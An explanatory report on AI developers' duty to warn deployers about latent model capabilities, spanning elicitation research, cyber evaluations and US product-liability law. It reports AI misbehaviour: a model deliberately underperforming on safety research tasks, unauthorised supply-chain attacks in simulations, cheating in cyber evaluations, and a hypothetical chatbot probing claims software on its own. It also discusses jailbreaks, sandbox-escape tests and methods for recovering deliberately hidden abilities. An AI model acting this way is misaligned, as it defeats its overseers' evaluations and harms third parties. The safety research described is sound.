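# A developer's duty to warn deployers about latent capabilities of general AI models

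## What a latent capability is and who needs to know about it

A latent capability is something a released AI model can do, or will do after modest effort by its users, that its developer had not established at release. A general AI model is a program, trained on a large amount of data, that can do many different tasks. The developer is the company that trains and releases the model, and a deployer is a business that builds it into a product or service or uses it in its own work. Developers test their models before release, but they later learn about capabilities the models already had from further tests, outside researchers and customers.

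A deployer may have designed a product around an earlier understanding of the model that is wrong, and the developer may be the only one who knows. The question is when the developer should tell deployers about a capability it has found or suspects, whom it should tell, and what it should say. A notice is a message about such a capability that the developer sends to deployers after the model's release.

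### From the developer to the person harmed

In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) illustrate the supply chain with a customer-service chatbot. One organisation provides the model, another hosts it, a third adds safety filters and company knowledge, and the customer shapes it further by using it. Suppose the third organisation is a regional insurer whose chatbot can look up claims and email policyholders.

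The developer holds the model's files. It can retrain the model, run it without any safeguards, and set the terms on which others get it. But it does not see the insurer's product. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that developers build these systems without necessarily knowing all the uses customers will find for them.

A developer whose model reaches the insurer through a cloud host sees even less. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells access to many developers' models through a service named Bedrock. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, AWS runs those models in accounts that the developers cannot enter, and it does not pass customers' prompts or the models' answers back to them. According to AWS's *Data retention*, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, requires human review of traffic as a condition of access to Claude Fable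 5, 5.1 and 5.2, so AWS keeps that traffic for up to 30 days and may review it, but even then Anthropic does not receive it. If the insurer's chatbot did something that nobody knew the model could do, the insurer and perhaps the host would have a record of it, but the developer would hear of it only if somebody chose to report it.

The insurer writes the chatbot's instructions and picks its tools, data and filters. Its instructions rank below the developer's and above the customer's. It cannot examine a model hosted by another company the way it could examine its own. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) gives the example of a firm that must explain its product's predictions using only what its suppliers provide. Deployers also tend to be smaller and less technically capable than developers, according to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), even though they adapt the model to the settings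 where harm occurs.

The customer, at the far end of the chain, knows best what she wants from the chatbot and what would happen if it failed, but she may know nothing about the limits and failures that people further up the chain have found. Outsiders can be affected too, such as a witness to a road accident whose address is in the claims database but who has never used the chatbot. The witness can't see or change how the chatbot works and depends entirely on someone else having been warned in time.

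The supply chain also branches, so a developer with a latent capability to disclose usually has many organisations to warn. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) report in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, one way to access OpenAI's models through the cloud, grew from more than 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of that year.

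The legal meaning of "deployer" is slightly narrower than the plain one. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, defines a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority outside private life. It calls a business that integrates a model into a system it supplies a "downstream provider" (European Commission, *Article 3*). The insurer, which builds and runs its own chatbot, would be both. The wider sense of "deployer" covers both roles, because a firm in either role needs the same information.

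### Capability, propensity and safeguard failure

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a definition from philosophy in which a system has the capability to do something exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". "Tried" is in quotation marks because the definition doesn't require any claim about what a model wants. It separates competence, having an ability, from performance, showing it on a given occasion. A model that fails a test may lack the ability, or the testers may have run the test badly.

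*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) puts the idea in a form that someone could measure. Take a model *M*, a range of questions *q* on some task and a range of ways *p* of wording the prompt, and score each answer with a metric *m*. The capability is present if the average score

E[*m*(*M*; *q*, *p*)] ≥ τ

stays significantly above a baseline τ and survives small changes of wording. One lucky answer does not count. The same paper then separates latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which the model can acquire only through explicit training.

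That line is a little too strict for the purpose of warnings. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples, typically costs less than 1 per cent of the original training, as Williams and colleagues note, and deployers do it routinely. So elicitation, the work of getting a model to show what it can do, includes further training as well as prompts, tools and computing time. Much of it happens through a scaffold, which is software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model did in a test and what it could do with better elicitation.

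Developers openly acknowledge that their tests can miss capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) describes its test results as a lower bound on what the models can do, since more prompting, fine-tuning, longer runs or a different scaffold could bring out behaviour that neither OpenAI nor its outside testers saw. Its introduction, however, presents tests at maximum reasoning effort as a way to get an upper bound. The two statements are consistent only if "upper" means the highest of the settings OpenAI tried.

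The second half of the definition of a latent capability concerns the developer's knowledge. If an ability takes clever prompting to reach, but the developer found and published it at release, it is latent in the sense of *The Master Key Hypothesis*, but the developer doesn't need to warn deployers about it.

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes capability as what a model can do and propensity as what it tends to do. An earlier paper by an overlapping team, *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but favours one gender or age group, so its allocations are unfair or wasteful even though it could have produced better ones. The paper also shows that the two need different measurements, because more capability always raises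 the chance of success, while a propensity helps only within a certain range. Suppose a system can choose $10 for certain, an even chance of $30, or a 1 per cent chance of $500. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so a very cautious system that takes the first option and a reckless one that takes the third both choose badly.

The insurer would want to know about both the model's capabilities and its propensities. The model's ability to find and exploit a flaw in claims software is a capability, while its tendency to look for flaws whenever an ordinary lookup fails is a propensity. A notice about the propensity would have to include how often this happens and under what conditions. A dangerous ability that the model never uses unasked is less urgent to report, unless the chatbot's users can ask the model to use it.

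Safeguard failure is a separate category. Safeguards are the trained refusals, filters and monitoring that hold back abilities the developer already knows about. A crafted prompt that gets around them, called a "jailbreak", gives people access to an ability the model already had. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the AI Act, lists capabilities and propensities separately and puts vulnerability to the removal of guardrails under another heading, which covers a model's configuration and surroundings.

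A case from June 2026 illustrates the difference between a latent capability and a flaw in a safeguard. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9 and kept Claude Mythos, the version without safeguards, for trusted organisations. On June 12 the US government restricted both because of a cybersecurity jailbreak, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 with the jailbreak addressed. Anthropic already knew the model was skilled at hacking, since it was limiting who could use the version without safeguards, so the discovery was the flaw in the safeguards. The two may seem alike to a deployer, because in either case its product can suddenly do something it did not do before. But a developer can respond to a jailbreak by fixing the safeguard, whereas a capability that nobody knew about may have no safeguard at all.

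### What the developer knew, and about which model

Some capabilities are known at release. According to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry at launch. TechSpot's *OpenAI welcomes the "AGI era" with GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 as its first model rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. A system card is a developer's document describing a model's intended uses, test results, limits and safeguards; a model card covers the model alone. A deployer who reads the card learns about such capabilities before building anything.

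Other capabilities are discovered later. Suppose that six months after release, a researcher gives the insurer's model a scaffold with a tool for running code and a hundred attempts to break into a copy of widely used claims software. The model succeeds, even though it has not been changed since release.

A developer may suspect that a model has a capability without having confirmed it. OpenAI wrote in its system card for GPT-5 that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm, but it took precautions anyway. In that case the suspicion arose before release. It can also arise afterwards, when a closely related model turns out to have the capability, or when one test run succeeds and the next ten fail.

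There is no sharp line between knowing that a model has a capability and suspecting it. Three of four biological tests of the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, came out above OpenAI's indicative thresholds, and on that basis the company continued to treat the model as highly capable. OpenAI was deciding how to act on incomplete evidence, as a developer considering whether to warn deployers will usually have to do.

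The August version raises another difficulty. OpenAI put it into ChatGPT but kept the July version of GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, its coding tool, and in ChatGPT Work, so two models shared one name and OpenAI told them apart by month. In the strict sense, a latent capability is one discovered in a model whose files have not changed. If the August version could do something the July version could not, that would be a capability of a different model, and the documents for that release would be the place to describe it. Versions of one model may also differ in their fine-tuning, tools and safeguards, so a deployer who receives only the model's name cannot tell whether a warning applies to its product.

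### What a warning lets people do

The insurer that learns its chatbot could break into claims software can take away the tool that runs code, if the chatbot has one. It can also narrow the chatbot's permissions, so that it can read only one claim at a time and change none. The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) asks developers and operators to grant an AI system only the permissions on other systems that its function requires, and to assess the risk of those permissions. The insurer can add monitoring, with an alert for strange database queries and a clerk who approves outgoing emails, or it can stop using the model. It can do all of this without understanding the model's insides, but it needs to know what to guard against, and a vague warning gives little help with that.

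A developer can also act on its own if its model is hosted, meaning that the model stays on the developer's or a cloud company's servers and customers reach it over the internet. In a June 2026 statement, reproduced by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), Anthropic said it received the government's directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a guide for affected businesses from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reports that Anthropic announced the same day that it had disabled both models for every customer. Such a fast withdrawal protects outsiders from the model but leaves deployers with a product that has stopped working. Developers can also impose milder restrictions, such as the human review that Anthropic requires for Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 on AWS.

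An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download, run and alter. Its developer can take the files off its own page but cannot reach the copies. For AI systems, the AI Act defines "withdrawal" as preventing further supply and "recall" as getting a system back, taking it out of service or disabling it. The developer of an open-weight model can do something like a withdrawal by ending its own downloads, but it has no way to carry out a recall. Williams and colleagues write that a firm holding the files may be better placed than a customer of a hosted service to find and reduce risks from its own modifications, which partly makes up for this. Still, a notice is close to the only tool the developer has left, and it may not know the names of the people who should get one.

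### Four senses of "duty"

A claim that a developer has a duty to warn may be moral, or it may rest on tort law, a statute or a contract. A developer can easily have one of these duties without the others. If it suspects that its model can break into claims software and says nothing, it may have broken no promise, and it may face no lawsuit for damages while nobody has been harmed, but many people would still think it had done wrong.

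The moral case for a duty to warn starts from what the developer knows and how easily it can tell deployers. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* observes, however, that moral responsibility in these chains is spread over actors who may be hard to identify, and that no one controls the whole chain. This is a good reason not to blame the developer for everything its model does in other people's products, but a weaker reason for the developer to stay silent, because far fewer actors may know about a new finding than share responsibility.

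Tort is the part of private law that lets people claim compensation from those who wrongfully harmed them. Failure to warn is the tort claim that a product caused harm because its supplier did not disclose a risk. A post-sale duty to warn extends this to risks that the supplier learns of, or should learn of, after the sale. Suppliers sometimes answer that they sold to a sophisticated intermediary, a knowledgeable buyer they could reasonably rely on to pass warnings along. It is far from obvious whether a regional insurer is such a buyer when the product is a general AI model.

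A statutory duty can bind developers before anyone is hurt. Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers of general models to document them and to inform firms that plan to integrate them. Developers who sign the European Commission's code also commit to keeping that documentation up to date, and that commitment could cover a capability found after release.

A contractual duty to warn depends on what the parties agreed. Contracts in this market already pass safety conditions down the supply chain. For example, AWS's customers must accept retention and review of their traffic before they can use Claude Fable 5. A deployer with enough bargaining power could ask the developer to promise to report new findings within a set number of days. But an insurer that buys through a cloud host may have a contract only with the host, which did not train the model and may know no more about it than the insurer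 does.

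## Why testing before release misses capabilities

A developer tests a new model for a limited time, with the prompts, tools and budget it has, and only on tasks that someone has thought of. Deployers then use the model for months or years, and most of them write different prompts, attach tools and scaffolds, pay for more computing time per task, train the model further, or give it a job that no tester tried. Any of these changes can bring out an ability that the developer's tests missed. The changes differ widely in cost and in how easily a deployer could make them by accident.

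### Prompts, tools and scaffolds

The prompt is the easiest thing to change. A tester can reword the question, add worked examples, or use prefilling, which means writing the opening words of the answer and letting the model continue. According to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), prefilling needs no training or examples and can partly recover an ability that someone has trained a model to suppress. Such prompt changes take a few hours, and deployers make them all the time. To reduce arithmetic mistakes, the insurer might tell its chatbot to work through each claim step by step and check its own answers, but the same instruction may also improve the chatbot at tasks the insurer never had in mind.

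Tools can make a bigger difference. A model without tools can write a program that attacks a website but cannot run it. With a tool that runs code, the model can try the program, read the error message and fix the mistake, and a scaffold lets it repeat this for hours. An engineer can build a scaffold in days or weeks, or install a ready-made one in much less time. Adding tools is probably the easiest way to bring out a hidden ability by accident, because it is ordinary product work and few people think of it as changing what the model can do. An insurer that adds a code tool so its chatbot can chart claims also gives the chatbot a way to probe the claims software.

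Different enhancements help on different tasks, so their effects are hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase the computation spent on training to improve performance as much as the enhancement does. If *P*(*C*) is the score of a model trained with an amount *C* of computation, and *P*′(*C*) is the score of the same model with the enhancement, the gain is the number *g* for which

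*P*(*gC*) = *P*′(*C*).

Suppose that every tenfold increase in training computation adds 10 points on some test, and that a scaffold raises a model's score from 40 to 47. If *g* is the factor by which training computation would have to grow to produce the same gain, then 10 × log₁₀ *g* = 7, so *g* = 10^0.7, or about 5. This estimate depends heavily on the test. If a tenfold increase added 20 points, the same seven-point gain would match only a 2.2-fold increase in computation.

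Davidson and colleagues reviewed five types of enhancement: tools, prompting methods, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and ways of generating training data. Most of the enhancements improved benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and some by more than a twentyfold increase. They ran no experiments of their own, and the models date from 2023, so the figures are out of date. The comparison with training computation still matters, because a developer that tests a model without scaffolds, and then sells it to people who will build them, may have tested something closer to a model with a fifth of the training computation of the system its customers will use. The paper also points out that a wide range of people can make these enhancements, so the developer may not be the first to see the result.

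### Computing time per task

Models read and write text in tokens, which are chunks about as long as a short word. Testers normally cap the number of tokens a model may use on one task. A model that reaches the cap fails the task, even if it was halfway to a solution.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised the caps to see how much they mattered. The work comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models before and after release. The team gave five benchmarks to six OpenAI and Anthropic models dating from May 2025 to March 2026, with caps ranging from 5 million to 30 million tokens. A model could submit up to 999 answers to a task, and when its working text grew past 130,000 tokens, it replaced the earlier parts with a summary. In half the runs the model learned whether each answer was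 right, and in the other half it got only an acknowledgement. The team deliberately kept these methods simple and did not tune the scaffold to any one benchmark, so better elicitation could well have produced larger gains.

| Benchmark | Field | Usual cap (tokens) | Raised cap (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
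| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Clinical reasoning | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains are averages across models, with a spread nearly as large as the gain itself, and the FrontierMath set had only 12 problems. The small gains on the software tests are less surprising, because testers already allow millions of tokens there. That explanation doesn't fit HealthBench, where the usual cap is very small and raising it more than 600-fold produced almost no gain.

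The scoring was also generous, since a task counted as solved if any submission was correct. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission, solve rates fell on most of the benchmarks. A customer who asks the insurer's chatbot one question will see something like the lower rate, but an attacker may see the higher one, because an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submission added 25.2 points when the model learned whether it was right, and 9.3 points when it did not. Real exams rarely give that feedback during the test, but hacking often does, because an attacker can see whether a password opens the account.

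For cybersecurity the team used results that the institute had already collected under nearly the same rules. These included 71 "capture the flag" tasks, in which a model has to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The team measured how fast each model was still improving when it reached the cap of 50 million tokens. If *y* is the score at a given budget, the rate is

[*y*(cap) − *y*(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2,

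which gives percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. A model that rose from 60 to 63 per cent over the last doubling would be improving at about 10 points per tenfold increase. All ten models were above the team's threshold of 1 point, so none had levelled off. That is a low bar, though, since a rise of 0.3 of a point over the last doubling would clear it. The result shows that 50 million tokens was not enough to find the models' limits, and leaves open how far away those limits were.

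Yet much of the published evidence on cyber ability comes from tests with far smaller token budgets. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, that estimate assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens, a twentieth of the cap in the capture-the-flag tests. The institute has since found that raising such limits changes models' measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks they can solve and the apparent speed of progress.

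The number of attempts matters as well as their length. The AI Security Institute's "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In April 2026 the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and had completed 22 steps on average. If the true success rate is 30 per cent and the attempts are independent, a tester who made only five attempts would have about a one-in-six chance of seeing no success (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17).

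Although one lucky answer is not a capability, a scaffold can produce correct answers reliably by making repeated attempts, if it can detect when one succeeds. If each independent attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 500 attempts is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, which is over 99 per cent.

A deployer can easily give a model more computing time without meaning to test anything. It might raise a spending limit, let the software retry after an error, or run a long job overnight. It may not even have to spend more. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) considers a user whose token budget grows exponentially from more efficient hardware and software alone. A test budget that looked large at release can therefore look small two years later, when the same model may still be running in a product.

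Newer models also make better use of large budgets. McFadyen and colleagues found that each generation solved harder tasks than the one before and, on most of the benchmarks, succeeded in a larger share of its attempts. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving. A developer that tests this year's model under last year's budget cap will probably miss more capabilities than it did last year.

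### Further training and planted abilities

Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that no prompt seems to. To test how well this works, researchers need a model that they know has a hidden ability, and they usually build the ability in themselves. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes models that researchers trained to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password. The researchers then tried to recover the abilities without the password.

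Because the model's score with the password shows its true ability, researchers can measure how well each elicitation method works. If a model answers 70 per cent of questions correctly with the password and 10 per cent without it, a method that raises the second figure to 55 per cent has recovered (55 − 10)/(70 − 10), or three-quarters, of the performance lost without the password.

In the 2024 experiments, a few high-quality demonstrations were often enough to recover the ability, even when they all came from a narrow field. When the researchers had no demonstrations but could judge the model's answers, they used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. That often worked too, though somewhat less reliably.

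The finding about narrow demonstrations suggests that a deployer could do this by accident. The insurer might fine-tune its model on a few hundred well-handled claims to get better letters, and the model might also improve at tasks unlike the examples. The experiments don't show that this happens with abilities that nobody has locked, but they give the insurer a reason to repeat its own checks after fine-tuning.

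Researchers have since tried to make the planted abilities harder to recover. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability* describes a model that underwent "circuit breaking" after the password training, so that both its internal activity and its answers differ when the password is missing. The paper assumes that this makes the abilities harder to elicit.

If testers can't find an ability that they planted in a model themselves, they have little reason to trust the same method on a model they know nothing about. Success is harder to interpret. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), another paper from the AI Security Institute, warns that password-locked models may be easier to elicit than models that underperform without having been deliberately trained to. The lock was trained in recently, and more training may simply undo it. The study also used only ten test models, all variants of Llama 3.3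 70B, and one team of testers. The paper describes this as too few to estimate how often such methods work. Experiments with planted abilities also can't show how many undiscovered abilities a developer's own model has.

Models may also underperform during testing. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* that GPT-6 Astra did so on some AI safety research tasks.

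A developer can narrow the gap by fine-tuning its own model the way an attacker would. OpenAI did this in August 2025, before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe trying to make gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the model on them by reinforcement learning, with access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve capture-the-flag challenges in a coding environment.

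Even after this training, gpt-oss scored below o3, an earlier OpenAI model that the company had already rated below "High" risk in both fields. gpt-oss might have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety advisory group reviewed the work and agreed that the larger model had not reached "High". The results contributed to the decision to release.

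A study like this comes closer than an ordinary test to an upper bound on a model's capabilities, because OpenAI had better training methods than most attackers and was trying to get a bad result. In those two fields, a deployer is unlikely to stumble on a capability that OpenAI tried and failed to elicit. But the bound holds only for the methods of August 2025. Copies of gpt-oss are still in circulation, and people can now run them with better scaffolds and larger token budgets. The study also provides little evidence about other fields.

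Developers sometimes try to prevent a dangerous ability by leaving the relevant material out of the training data. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute found that this worked well for open-weight protein models, but that fine-tuning might undo it. A developer that tests such a model and finds no dangerous ability therefore cannot assume that none will appear later.

### Tasks nobody thought to test

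Developers can't elicit an ability on a task they never test. A deployer can discover that ability when its own work happens to include the task, without changing the model or incurring any extra cost. Almost all discoveries of this kind are accidental.

A developer's training goals for a model are a poor guide to which cybersecurity abilities to test. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the AI Security Institute increasingly sees hacking ability as a by-product of general improvements in programming and in working alone. A developer that trains a model to program better may therefore also make it better at hacking, and would know this only if it ran the right test.

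Sometimes no test for a capability exists when a model is released. In March 2026 the AI Security Institute introduced what it described as the first benchmark to check systematically whether AI agents can break out of their sandboxes, the closed environments that companies had already been running them in for some time. In October the institute tested whether coding agents could rebuild specialised biological AI tools from limited published information. A developer that tested its model on biology and programming separately could easily miss an ability that depends on combining the two.

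Propensities are even easier to miss, because most tests ask a model to do something and then check whether it can. In September 2026 the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, carried out supply-chain attacks that nobody had authorised more often than earlier OpenAI models did. (A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will install.)

There is no good estimate of how much of the elicitation gap comes from untested tasks, because researchers have no benchmark results to compare for those tasks, as they do when they run the same benchmark with two token budgets.

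### The Zero Energy test

The strongest recent evidence on cyber ability comes from the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026). Zero Energy simulates the computer network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The designers planted a weak route for models to find in each of the institute's earlier simulations, but not in this one. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), the institute built Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

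GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs, without human help. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed, and its median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. The institute had not previously seen this behavior in its simulations.

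Several conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and no security staff were watching the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute intended. They had no login details, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after first breaking in. The network was also smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users. But the models had no internet access, which may have made the task harder.

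OpenAI had already warned about the general ability in August 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra, when it wrote that it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. A model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a broad goal. GPT-6 Astra had the "Critical" rating at its release, and OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating in its system card of 17 November.

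Zero Energy did not uncover a latent capability in the strict sense, because anyone who had read OpenAI's documents already knew that these models were dangerously good at hacking. The test did provide direct evidence that they could carry out a complete attack on a hardened network, which is one of the two ways to qualify as "Critical". It also provided a success rate and a price, which are useful to a deployer. A security manager at the insurer might take "Critical" to refer to spies and power stations, but would probably react differently to learning that a successful attack on a carefully designed company network cost about $168 in computing.

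Other outside tests were less conclusive. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security firm Irregular, reports results on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones and 39 per cent of the hard ones, compared with 14, 15 and 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite". A deployer who saw only these figures might have concluded that a well-defended network was still safe from GPT-6 Astra.

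Like any failed test, GPT-5.6 Sol's failure doesn't prove that the model can't do the task. According to Thesis9, the institute noted that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. A deployer that still uses GPT-5.6 Sol can conclude only that it is weaker than its successors at this task.

Timing is also a problem. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and expected it to stay hard for much longer than it did. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July, GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so a test that takes five months to build may be out of date when it is ready. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, about a week before its release. A median run of GPT-6 Astra would have taken almost half of that time. The institute calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling" because once a model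 succeeds in every run, the test can no longer show how much more the model could do.

### How much of the gap reaches deployers

These arguments may overstate the problem. Developers and outside testers now work much harder at elicitation than they did in 2023, which may be narrowing the gap between measured and actual capabilities. On both software benchmarks in the study by McFadyen and colleagues, budgets larger than the usual ones added almost nothing. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* notes that the benefit of extra computing time generally diminishes, and does so sharply on the "time horizon" measured by the evaluation group METR, which tracks how long a task a model can complete. OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra suggests that a careful developer can anticipate a capability before anyone has demonstrated it in full.

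This seems right for fields where testers already spend heavily and check answers automatically, most clearly programming. It is less convincing for cybersecurity, where all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, and it doesn't apply to tasks that nobody has tested. The average gap may well have shrunk, but a developer deciding whether to warn deployers has to worry about even a single ability its tests missed.

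The other objection is that the insurer's customers do not get GPT-6.2 Astra with its protections off. OpenAI says that the released GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that accounts that look risky face stricter limits. OpenAI gives the more permissive version of GPT-6.2 only to approved security users and monitors their use of it. Real networks may also have staff who notice an intruder, whereas the AI Security Institute acknowledged in July that its simulations had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute had also found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so some scores may overstate the models' abilities, although finding a route the designers did not intend can also be a sign of skill in a hacking test.

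A score from a test like Zero Energy is evidence about the model, but an insurer's risk also depends on its chatbot's tools, permissions and safeguards, so the score should not be treated as the chance that the chatbot will break into something. The insurer still needs to know the score, because it shows what could happen if the safeguards failed. A refusal rate of 91.5 per cent means that about one request in twelve got through. If repeated tries were independent, someone who made 12 of them would succeed at least once about two times in three. Real attempts are not independent, and monitoring may stop a persistent user early, so the true figure could be much lower. Refusals may also give little protection when nobody has made a forbidden request, as when a chatbot starts looking for security flaws after an ordinary claims lookup fails.

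For open-weight models, the score without safeguards is close to the right one to use, because anyone with the files can train the model to stop refusing. The AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. It cautioned that this finding could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would match the more recent jumps in ability. If they do keep pace, a model that can break into a network like Zero Energy could be free to download by the middle of 2027.

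## The duty to warn after sale in tort law

A developer that discovers a dangerous capability after release is in much the same position as a manufacturer that discovers a danger in a machine it has already sold. US courts have dealt with such manufacturers for decades, but the rules differ from state to state and may not all cover AI. According to K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026), courts are still deciding whether particular AI applications are products or services. If a court treated a model as a service, the developer could still be liable for negligence, but probably not under the stricter rules that apply only to products.

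### What a claimant has to prove

In *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc.* (2016), a case about a supplier of raw asbestos, the Supreme Court of California described three kinds of product defect. A manufacturing defect makes one item different from what its maker intended, as when a soda bottle explodes. A design defect is present in every item. A warning defect is a danger that people could have avoided or reduced if the seller had told them about it. A model that works as its developer intended can still have a warning defect.

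Suppose a customer gets the insurer's chatbot to break into the claims database, finds the address of the witness to a road accident, and attacks the witness there. If the witness sued the developer in California, the jury would probably hear the instruction in the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1205. Strict Liability* (2025). Its seven elements amount to a risk, knowledge of the risk, an inadequate warning, causation and injury.

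Sellers have a duty to warn only about substantial dangers that arise when people use or misuse the product in foreseeable ways and that ordinary consumers would not have recognised.

The witness would have to show that the risk was known, or knowable from generally accepted science, when the developer supplied the model. The developer could not rely on its staff's ignorance, because California courts hold a manufacturer to the knowledge of an expert in the field and expect it to keep up with new discoveries. But it could present evidence that no method available at the time would have revealed the capability.

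The witness would then have to show that the developer failed to warn adequately and that this failure was a substantial factor in the injury. If the insurer would have kept the same tools and permissions even after a perfect warning, the developer would not be liable.

The "known or knowable" standard mixes strict liability with negligence. A seller can be strictly liable for a defective product however careful it was, but it is liable in negligence only if it fell short of reasonable care. The Supreme Court of California observes that failure to warn has deeper roots in negligence than the other defects do, because nobody can find a missing warning by inspecting the product. A court therefore has to look at what the seller knew and did.

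California still allows both strict liability and negligence claims for failure to warn. Strict liability requires only that the risk was known or knowable, that a warning was feasible, and that its absence caused the injury. For negligence, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1222. Negligence* (2025) also requires that a reasonable seller in the same circumstances would have warned. A developer might therefore defeat a negligence claim if it delayed a notice for a good reason, such as keeping attackers from learning about the capability before deployers could respond. That reason would not, on the face of it, defeat a strict liability claim.

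Causation is hard to prove because it depends on what somebody would have done if they had been warned. Some states help claimants with a "heeding presumption". Once the claimant shows that a warning was inadequate, the court presumes that the user would have followed an adequate one, and the seller has to produce evidence to the contrary. ALFA International's *Danger! Danger! Will Robinson* (2022), a seminar paper for lawyers who defend manufacturers, counts 16 states that expressly recognise the presumption.

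The presumption grew out of a comment in the American Law Institute's 1965 Restatement. The Institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and academics that publishes summaries of case law called Restatements. The comment helped sellers by allowing those who give a warning to assume that people will read and follow it. Courts then used the same idea to help claimants, presuming that they would have followed a warning if the seller had given one. The 1998 Restatement called the old wording "unfortunate" and dropped it.

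If a court applied the presumption to a chatbot, the relevant reader of the warning would presumably be the insurer, since the witness could not have changed anything. The developer could then rebut the presumption with evidence of the insurer's habits, such as leaving security notices unopened. In a 2017 case from Puerto Rico, a federal appeals court rejected a claim about a warning missing from a boat's steering manual because no one had shown that anybody maintaining the boat ever looked at the manual.

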